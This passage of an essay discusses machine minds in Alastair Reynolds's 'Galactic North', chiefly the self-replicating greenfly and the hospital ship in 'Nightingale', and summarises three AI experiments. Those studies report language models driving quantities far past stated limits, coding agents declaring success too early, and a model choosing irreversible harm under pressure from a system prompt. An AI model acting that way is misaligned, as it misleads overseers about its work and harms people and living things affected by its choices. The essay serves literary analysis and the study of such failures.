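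Reynolds's remarks slightly favour the human reading. In an interview with John Knych from about 2025, he said that settling Mars would not make humanity safe, because every advance that lets us put people somewhere else also increases our ability to harm them there. One of his examples was a nanotechnology meltdown. He was talking about real space travel, not the greenfly, but his point also applies to a terraforming machine that dismantles planets.

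Reynolds said AI had given him ideas for stories and moral conflicts for his characters, but "there's no deeper thinking to it than that". His account of how "Galactic North" began doesn't mention the greenfly. He admired Joe Haldeman's "Tricentennial", a short story that covers some 3,000 years in brief scenes, and wanted to write one like it. In about 1997 he took a messy early draft to Milford, a writers' workshop in Britain. He made the pirate a pig because he didn't want regular space pirates.

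Writers on AI risk also don't appear to have made substantial use of the greenfly. The parable is a reader's interpretation and should be judged by how well it fits the story.

Reynolds told the online magazine *Science Fiction Weekly* that the story is "actually quite optimistic", because humanity gets thousands of good years before the next crisis and survives that one too, even if people have to abandon the galaxy. In a 2010 essay excerpted in the blog post *Optimism and Pessimism in Science Fiction*, he argued that any fiction in which humanity still exists several centuries from now is optimistic on some level, though he admitted that there is something fundamentally dark about the Revelation Space books. He told ActuSF, a French science fiction site, that he was "broadly optimistic" but expected rough times ahead.

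He is optimistic only by a low standard, since the people who leave on Hope are a tiny remnant of those the greenfly displaced. Still, they are able to leave, whereas in Bostrom's thought experiment a superintelligence would presumably notice anyone who tried and be able to stop them.

### Experiments on language models with a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether real AI systems respect a limit, using two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, the model has to keep a quantity near a target. The quantity drifts by a few units at each step, and the model replies with a whole number to add. It can't subtract, so when the level is too high it has to add nothing and wait. It sees the full history and its rewards, which include a penalty of ten points per unit of deviation once the level is more than ten units off. Each model had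 ten runs of 100 steps.

With one target, both models largely succeeded. With two independent targets, both sometimes behaved well for a while and then drove one quantity far past its limit. In the most extreme run printed in *BioBlue*, GPT-4o mini was already 301 units over on the second quantity when it began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and so on, with a few pauses, up to 325 at a time. It finished 10,978 above a target of 100. By then it was losing about 110,000 points a step and earning at most 325 for the amount added, but it was still keeping the first quantity close to its target.

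Another task gave the model ten units to divide between two totals at each step. It had no upper limit but rewarded keeping the totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results but did not prevent the failures.

These runs resemble the greenfly in that a system went far past its stated limit, even though the limit and the penalties were visible. The models could not copy themselves or acquire anything, however, and *BioBlue* gives no overall failure rate. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

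It is also unclear whether the models were maximizing anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have defaulted to maximizing when uncertain, or may have been imitating their own recent replies. A series that rises by five each time looks like a pattern the model is continuing, which would make the runaway more like a copying error than the pursuit of a goal. Hiding the earlier replies would be a good test, since the model doesn't really need them for the task. If the runaways disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause.

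More capable agents can fail in the opposite direction. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct valid items, and an external program checked the count. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but at 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition. The agents tend to give up or declare success too early, which isn't the greenfly's problem. But a machine with a capped goal also needs something like the external checker, because its own count may be unreliable.

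Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested whether a model gives weight to living things without being told to. They gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, operational decisions with one option that would do irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another that would benefit everyone. They then raised the pressure in six stages, which included telling it to treat one metric as its sole objective and to ignore side effects. Averaged over the stages, the model chose the irreversible harm about 25 per cent of the time. Three versions trained further on texts about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI chose it 0.4 to 8.6 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained version did worst of the three.

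When a system prompt told the original model to talk warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide, its average rose to 97 per cent. The average for the most robust retrained version rose only to about 7 per cent. The choices were all hypothetical and the model had to make each one almost immediately, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would do such harm in practice. They do suggest that training can supply some of the concern for living things that the greenfly lack, and that without that training a single instruction can remove most of the concern a model has.

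## The other machine minds in the collection

The hospital ship in "Nightingale" is the machine in the collection most like the greenfly, since people built both to be helpful and both do terrible harm. The greenfly take no account of the people they displace, while the ship cares so much about what happens to soldiers that it starts killing and mutilating them. It goes wrong by thinking about its purpose, which the greenfly never seem to do.

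### A hospital ship that stops healing

"Nightingale" begins on Sky's Edge, a colony world, soon after a ceasefire. Dexia Scarrow, a former soldier, joins a team hunting Colonel Jax, a war criminal hiding on the *Nightingale*. The ship treated the wounded of both sides, and most people believe it no longer exists. The team finds it running, with machines harvesting far more cultured skin than routine testing would need. Its robots overpower the team. The ship then offers to let Dexia see Jax, and afterwards to kill him and let the team take him home. She finds that the ship has turned him into a huge living monument, and he explains why.

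The ship's job was to save soldiers, but the ones it saved went back to fight, which kept the war supplied with troops. Unable to accept this, it left Sky's Edge and killed everyone on board except Jax. It was about to kill him too when it thought of making him into a monument that would stop the fighting, and it has worked on him ever since. Now it decides to replace him with a better monument and joins the five team members into a single body. Nobody on Sky's Edge can separate them. They become celebrities, a living symbol of the ceasefire, and suffer severe psychological damage.

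This reasoning starts sensibly, and any army doctor might worry about the same thing, but the killing doesn't follow from it. The ship could have kept its patients out of the war by leaving with them alive. The monument is also a poor plan, because the fighting has already stopped by the time the ship finishes it, so at most it helps the peace last.

The ship may be mad. In *Classics Revisited* (2013), a reviewer notes the hunters' worry about whether the ship can be sane with nothing to do, and treats the question as open. The ship's patience and planning don't settle it, since a deranged mind can also be patient.

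It is also unclear how far the ship has changed its purpose. It may always have wanted fewer soldiers to suffer and changed only its method, or it may have wanted to heal the patient in front of it and given that up altogether. Either way, it has asked what its work is for. A greenfly that asked the same question might spare inhabited planets, because the people on them already have homes, but the *Nightingale* concludes that it can use people as building material. A machine's ability to reconsider its purpose is therefore only as safe as the values that guide it, and nobody in the story can overrule the ship's conclusion.

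Duncan Lawie, in Strange Horizons, compared the ship to a witch who is careful about what she promises. The comparison fits its offer to Dexia, which covers whether the team will leave but not in what shape. Lawie also identified the ship as a gamma-level intelligence, which Reynolds's glossary defines as a simulation of an invented personality that need not be "Turing compliant", or able to pass for a person in conversation. The most deliberate machine in the book belongs to the lowest class of simulated mind, but the classes are based on where a mind came from and reveal little about what it can do.

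### Minds inside an engine and a wall

In "Weather", the machinery turns out to contain a person. Pirates attack the merchant ship *Petronel*, but debris wrecks their ship, and the *Petronel*'s shipmaster, Inigo, rescues a Conjoiner woman from it. He calls her Weather because her real name is a flow of symbols describing a rare state of a gas giant's atmosphere. One of the *Petronel*'s engines is failing, and the ship is stuck at a quarter of the speed of light. Lawie pointed out that this is too slow to reach anywhere useful in a lifetime and too fast for anyone to get off.

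Only Conjoiners understand these engines, which can explode if anyone else opens them. Weather opens one and shows Inigo the living brain inside. The brain performs the continuous calculations that keep the engine's energy under control, but it is damaged and can no longer keep up. Weather joins it to share the work.

SciFi Mind's *Galactic North by Alastair Reynolds* describes the brain as a Conjoiner who dedicated his life to the task, which Conjoiners consider a great honour. In that account, Inigo tells Weather they will meet again but knows they won't. Another summary is more hopeful: Weather makes him promise to bring other Conjoiners to help when the ship arrives. Both versions imply that the Ultras, who fear and hate Conjoiners, have been depending on a Conjoiner mind to fly.

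The Great Wall of Mars, in the story of the same name, also depends on a hidden mind. It is a ring 2,000 kilometres wide and 200 kilometres high that holds in a breathable atmosphere. According to the story's opening, which BingeBooks offers as a sample, roots drew ore from the ground to feed the Wall's growth, and it spread outward at 20 kilometres a year. It was a terraforming machine that, like the greenfly, built more of itself from local rock, but it grew at a steady rate instead of doubling. Starting from a ring 1,000 kilometres across, it would have needed about 500 years to cover Mars, which would have given people plenty of time to reconsider. But a viral weapon crippled its replicating systems during a war, and the ecosystem inside began to die.

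The Wall is still standing because a girl named Felka directs its repairs. Sandra Voi, who designed it, is surprised that it has lasted and supposes that some of its repair systems have survived. Felka lives in the Conjoiners' underground nest, where she ignores everyone and waves her hands as if playing a game. Nevil Clavain, a soldier on a peace mission, realises what she is doing after he receives implants that let him see what the Conjoiners see.

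Accounts differ on how Felka came to be this way. In one, she is the result of a failed experiment to improve intelligence by altering the brain before birth. SciFi Mind presents her as an extreme case of something common among Conjoiners, who may devote themselves to one vital task. Galiana, the Conjoiners' leader, thinks Felka's life will end when the task does and is willing to leave her behind when the nest falls. Clavain goes back for her and proves to be right. Felka outlives her only purpose, and in the next story, "Glacial", she is slowly becoming more like other people.

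In the same story, robot worms left over from the war still infest a hundred places across the solar system fifteen years after the ceasefire. One tears open the shuttle carrying Clavain and Voi, who helped negotiate the peace and has come as a neutral observer. Clavain blows the worm into segments, which will take several hours to rejoin, but other worms kill Voi soon afterwards. Like the greenfly, the worms carry on after the reason for building them has gone, but the story's opening mentions only that they repair themselves, not that they breed.

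### Conjoiners, and whether joining is a gift or a theft

Conjoiners become more intelligent by linking people together. According to SciFi Mind, each remains an individual rather than a clone or part of one creature, but implants let them share memories and experiences in a state they call Transenlightenment. They can live apart but are at their best close to the nest. When Clavain first experiences Transenlightenment, he finds that language has no words for "going from a single to a networked topology of self".

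The Conjoiners number only a few thousand at this stage, and their enemies consistently misunderstand them. Galiana keeps launching shuttles that the Coalition for Neural Purity, an alliance opposed to altering minds, shoots down with everyone aboard. Voi suggests that the lives may not matter much to Galiana, and doubts that anyone can guess how a hive mind thinks. The shuttles actually carry brain-dead clones, and they distract the Coalition from the ships that the Conjoiners are launching through a tunnel to Phobos, a moon where they have built a shipyard. Voi misread the launches, but her conclusion about Galiana's values wasn't entirely wrong, since Galiana would easily have left Felka to die.

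In "Weather", the *Petronel*'s captain, Van Ness, has a personal reason to hate Conjoiners. During the war they took his wife and linked her to themselves without her consent. When he met her again, she didn't seem to know him or care about him. Weather tells Inigo that her people meant it as a kindness and failed to realise what it would do to those who loved the people they took. Later she recites to Van Ness a love letter that his wife, now dead, left in the Conjoiners' shared memory. His wife had thought of him constantly, tried to find him and suffered because she couldn't. Van Ness relents and lets Weather near the engines.

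If the letter is genuine, joining did not destroy the woman Van Ness married, which was his worst fear. It doesn't show that the Conjoiners had any right to take her. Even if she had come to value the change, her approval would be weak evidence, because they had altered her mind. Van Ness also can't check the letter, which comes from a prisoner who needs his trust. Reynolds seems to intend it as sincere, and SciFi Mind reads it that way.

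Clavain's case is no clearer. Galiana had once held him prisoner without putting any machines in him, which helped persuade him that Conjoiners could show mercy. When he returns, she puts some in while treating his head wound. During the escape to Phobos, she warns him that the deceleration will kill him unless he accepts more, and he agrees. Lawie observed that Clavain repeatedly has to choose between compromise and death. He ends up content among the Conjoiners, but he never gets to choose freely between joining them and staying as he was.

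### Copies and imitations of people

A beta-level simulation imitates how a real person behaves, while an alpha-level one copies the detailed structure of the brain. According to the glossary, beta-levels have little or no legal protection in most places. The glossary also describes officials who can track down and delete every simulation of a criminal, and a failed experiment in copying minds, which had eighty victims.

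Katia, in "Dilation Sleep", is a beta-level simulation of Uri Sagdev's wife. Uri left his wife behind when he fled the Melding Plague aboard a starship, and he secretly made the simulation for company. Katia wakes him from frozen sleep and tells him that a crewmate, Janos, has caught the plague and needs immediate brain surgery. Uri operates, troubled by a ghostly figure that keeps appearing. As he removes the last implant from the visual cortex, Katia lets slip that Uri himself is the patient. The plague has also infected the ship's computer, and this infection caused the ghostly figure and now destroys Katia. The surgery leaves Uri blind. He later makes a poor copy of Katia and destroys it.

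The summaries don't include Katia's reason for lying. Presumably she thought he couldn't have gone through with surgery on his own brain, and he had already put off having his implants removed until it was too late. Her deception probably saves his life, and the *Nightingale* could similarly defend its own deception by pointing to the lives its monument might save. But Katia is trying to help the person she deceives, while the ship sacrifices the people it deceives to help others.

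"Galactic North" uses both kinds of copy. Irravel dies after the fight with the pirates in 2328, but her crew preserve her body and have her brain scanned into the ship's computer at Yellowstone, a major colony, in 2415. This makes her an alpha-level, and by 2658 she has a cloned body. The tiny medical machines that keep Markarian alive in old age gradually absorb him, until only software that simulates his behaviour is left. Irravel discovers this when she boards his ship around AD 40,000. It isn't clear when it happened, so the Markarian who explained himself to her in 9730 may already have been an imitation. The colonists she has been chasing survive as alpha-level scans with their genetic records, so most of the people she finally saves from the greenfly are copies too.

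### A possible mind in the ice

The strangest candidate for a mind in the collection is a network of worms and ice tunnels in "Glacial", rather than a machine or a copy of a person. Clavain and Galiana explore an American colony on the ice planet Diadem, where everyone but one frozen survivor has died. Native worms tunnel through the ice, and chemicals on the tunnel walls determine which way they turn. The tunnels resemble the connections in a brain, with the worms carrying the signals, and together they process information.

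A colonist named Setterholm believed that the worm colony in the ice was conscious or becoming so. The base's fusion reactor needed ice, and mining it would have killed the worms. Setterholm murdered everyone else at the base to stop the mining, then took the identity of one of his victims, Iverson. The Conjoiners revive him, believing he is Iverson. Clavain exposes him by driving an ice pick into the worm colony, which Setterholm can't bear to watch. He attacks Clavain, who kills him by making his new implants malfunction.

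Setterholm makes the opposite mistake to the greenfly, which treat inhabited planets as raw material. He values a possible mind so highly that he kills people to protect it. Nobody in the story establishes that the tunnels are conscious, and even if they are, he could have told the others what he had found before deciding to kill them.

The remaining two stories, "A Spy in Europa" and "Grafenwalder's Bestiary", are more concerned with engineered bodies than with machine minds.

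### Irravel's conditioning

Irravel is human, but Ultras have installed a goal in her by conditioning her to feel towards her 20,000 frozen passengers as a mother feels towards her children. The conditioning keeps her from giving up the codes to their caskets under torture. In 2328, during an armed standoff, it makes her offer Run Seven the rest of her crew, including Remontoire, in exchange for the passengers. The conditioning survives her death, because a faithful copy of her brain includes it, and it keeps her chasing Markarian for thousands of years.

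The goal is finite, and she could finish it by getting the passengers to safety, but it sets no limit on what she may sacrifice to do so. It also covers only the passengers. She withholds their codes but gives the pirates the greenfly and the codes that activate them, which is much worse for everyone else. Anyone might have given up the greenfly under torture, so the conditioning may not be to blame for that, but it strengthened her resistance only where her employers had thought to.

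She never forgives Markarian for giving up the casket codes, although he did it to save her. The reviewer in *Classics Revisited* found sympathy shifting from her to him as her pursuit put more and more at risk, and also saw the story as showing a simple drive that grows more complicated with age. The story partly supports that second reading, since she comes to want revenge and an explanation as well as the passengers. The conditioning also does some good, because without it she would probably have given up long before AD 40,000, and the colonists would not have reached Hope.

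### Is there room for an AI singularity?

Lawie's claim that Revelation Space has no room for an AI singularity fits these eight stories well. He contrasted Reynolds with Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* is about runaway machine intelligence, and attributed the difference to their backgrounds, calling Stross a "computer geek" and Reynolds a "space nerd". None of the machines in *Galactic North* makes itself steadily more intelligent. The greenfly win through their numbers, and the *Nightingale* uses its abilities for surgery. When a job needs exceptional calculation, as in the starship engine, the Conjoiners use a brain. Computers can outdo people at narrow tasks, such as reading all of the enormous peace treaty in "Great Wall of Mars", but people decide what to do with the loophole in it.

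The Conjoiners are the best objection to his claim. They greatly increase their intelligence within a short time and then make starflight practical. This is close to what people expect of a singularity, except that it starts from human brains. But it doesn't accelerate without limit, and by the end of "Galactic North" Remontoire's group is calling for help. Other stories set in the same universe give more room to powerful machines, including the Inhibitors and the Clockmaker, an artificial intelligence in the later novel *The Prefect* (2007).

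Reynolds has long expected a future more like the Conjoiners than the singularity. In an interview that Lightspeed published in 2012, he predicted a convergence in which space probes become more autonomous while people in space become a little more like machines, perhaps with augmented minds. He told Geek Chocolate in April 2014 that a robot close to sentience would want free will and resent not having it, which fairly describes the *Nightingale*. He had also just written "In Babelsberg", about an intelligent space probe that comes home a celebrity but damaged by its time away.

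In the same conversation he said he didn't expect AI to change dramatically in our lifetimes. He called machine translation and language comprehension "sleights of hand", with no mind behind them. AI has since changed dramatically, but his views have only partly changed. He told John Knych in about 2025 that large language models were technically impressive but just a very powerful predictive text generator. He could see good uses for them in searching medical records for patterns no human would notice. He had once thought the creative arts were safe from automation, but no longer did. He was furious that some twenty of his titles were in a library of pirated books that Meta had used to train its AI, and in May 2026 he still counted such scraping among writers' legitimate complaints.

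Three AI conferences had invited Reynolds to speak that year, and he had told people that he was "just making it up". He said the grades of consciousness in *Revelation Space* had no real scholarship behind them. He had always used "AI" to mean a machine that emulates consciousness on some level, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. By that definition the *Nightingale* is an AI, but nothing in the summaries of "Galactic North" suggests that the greenfly are.
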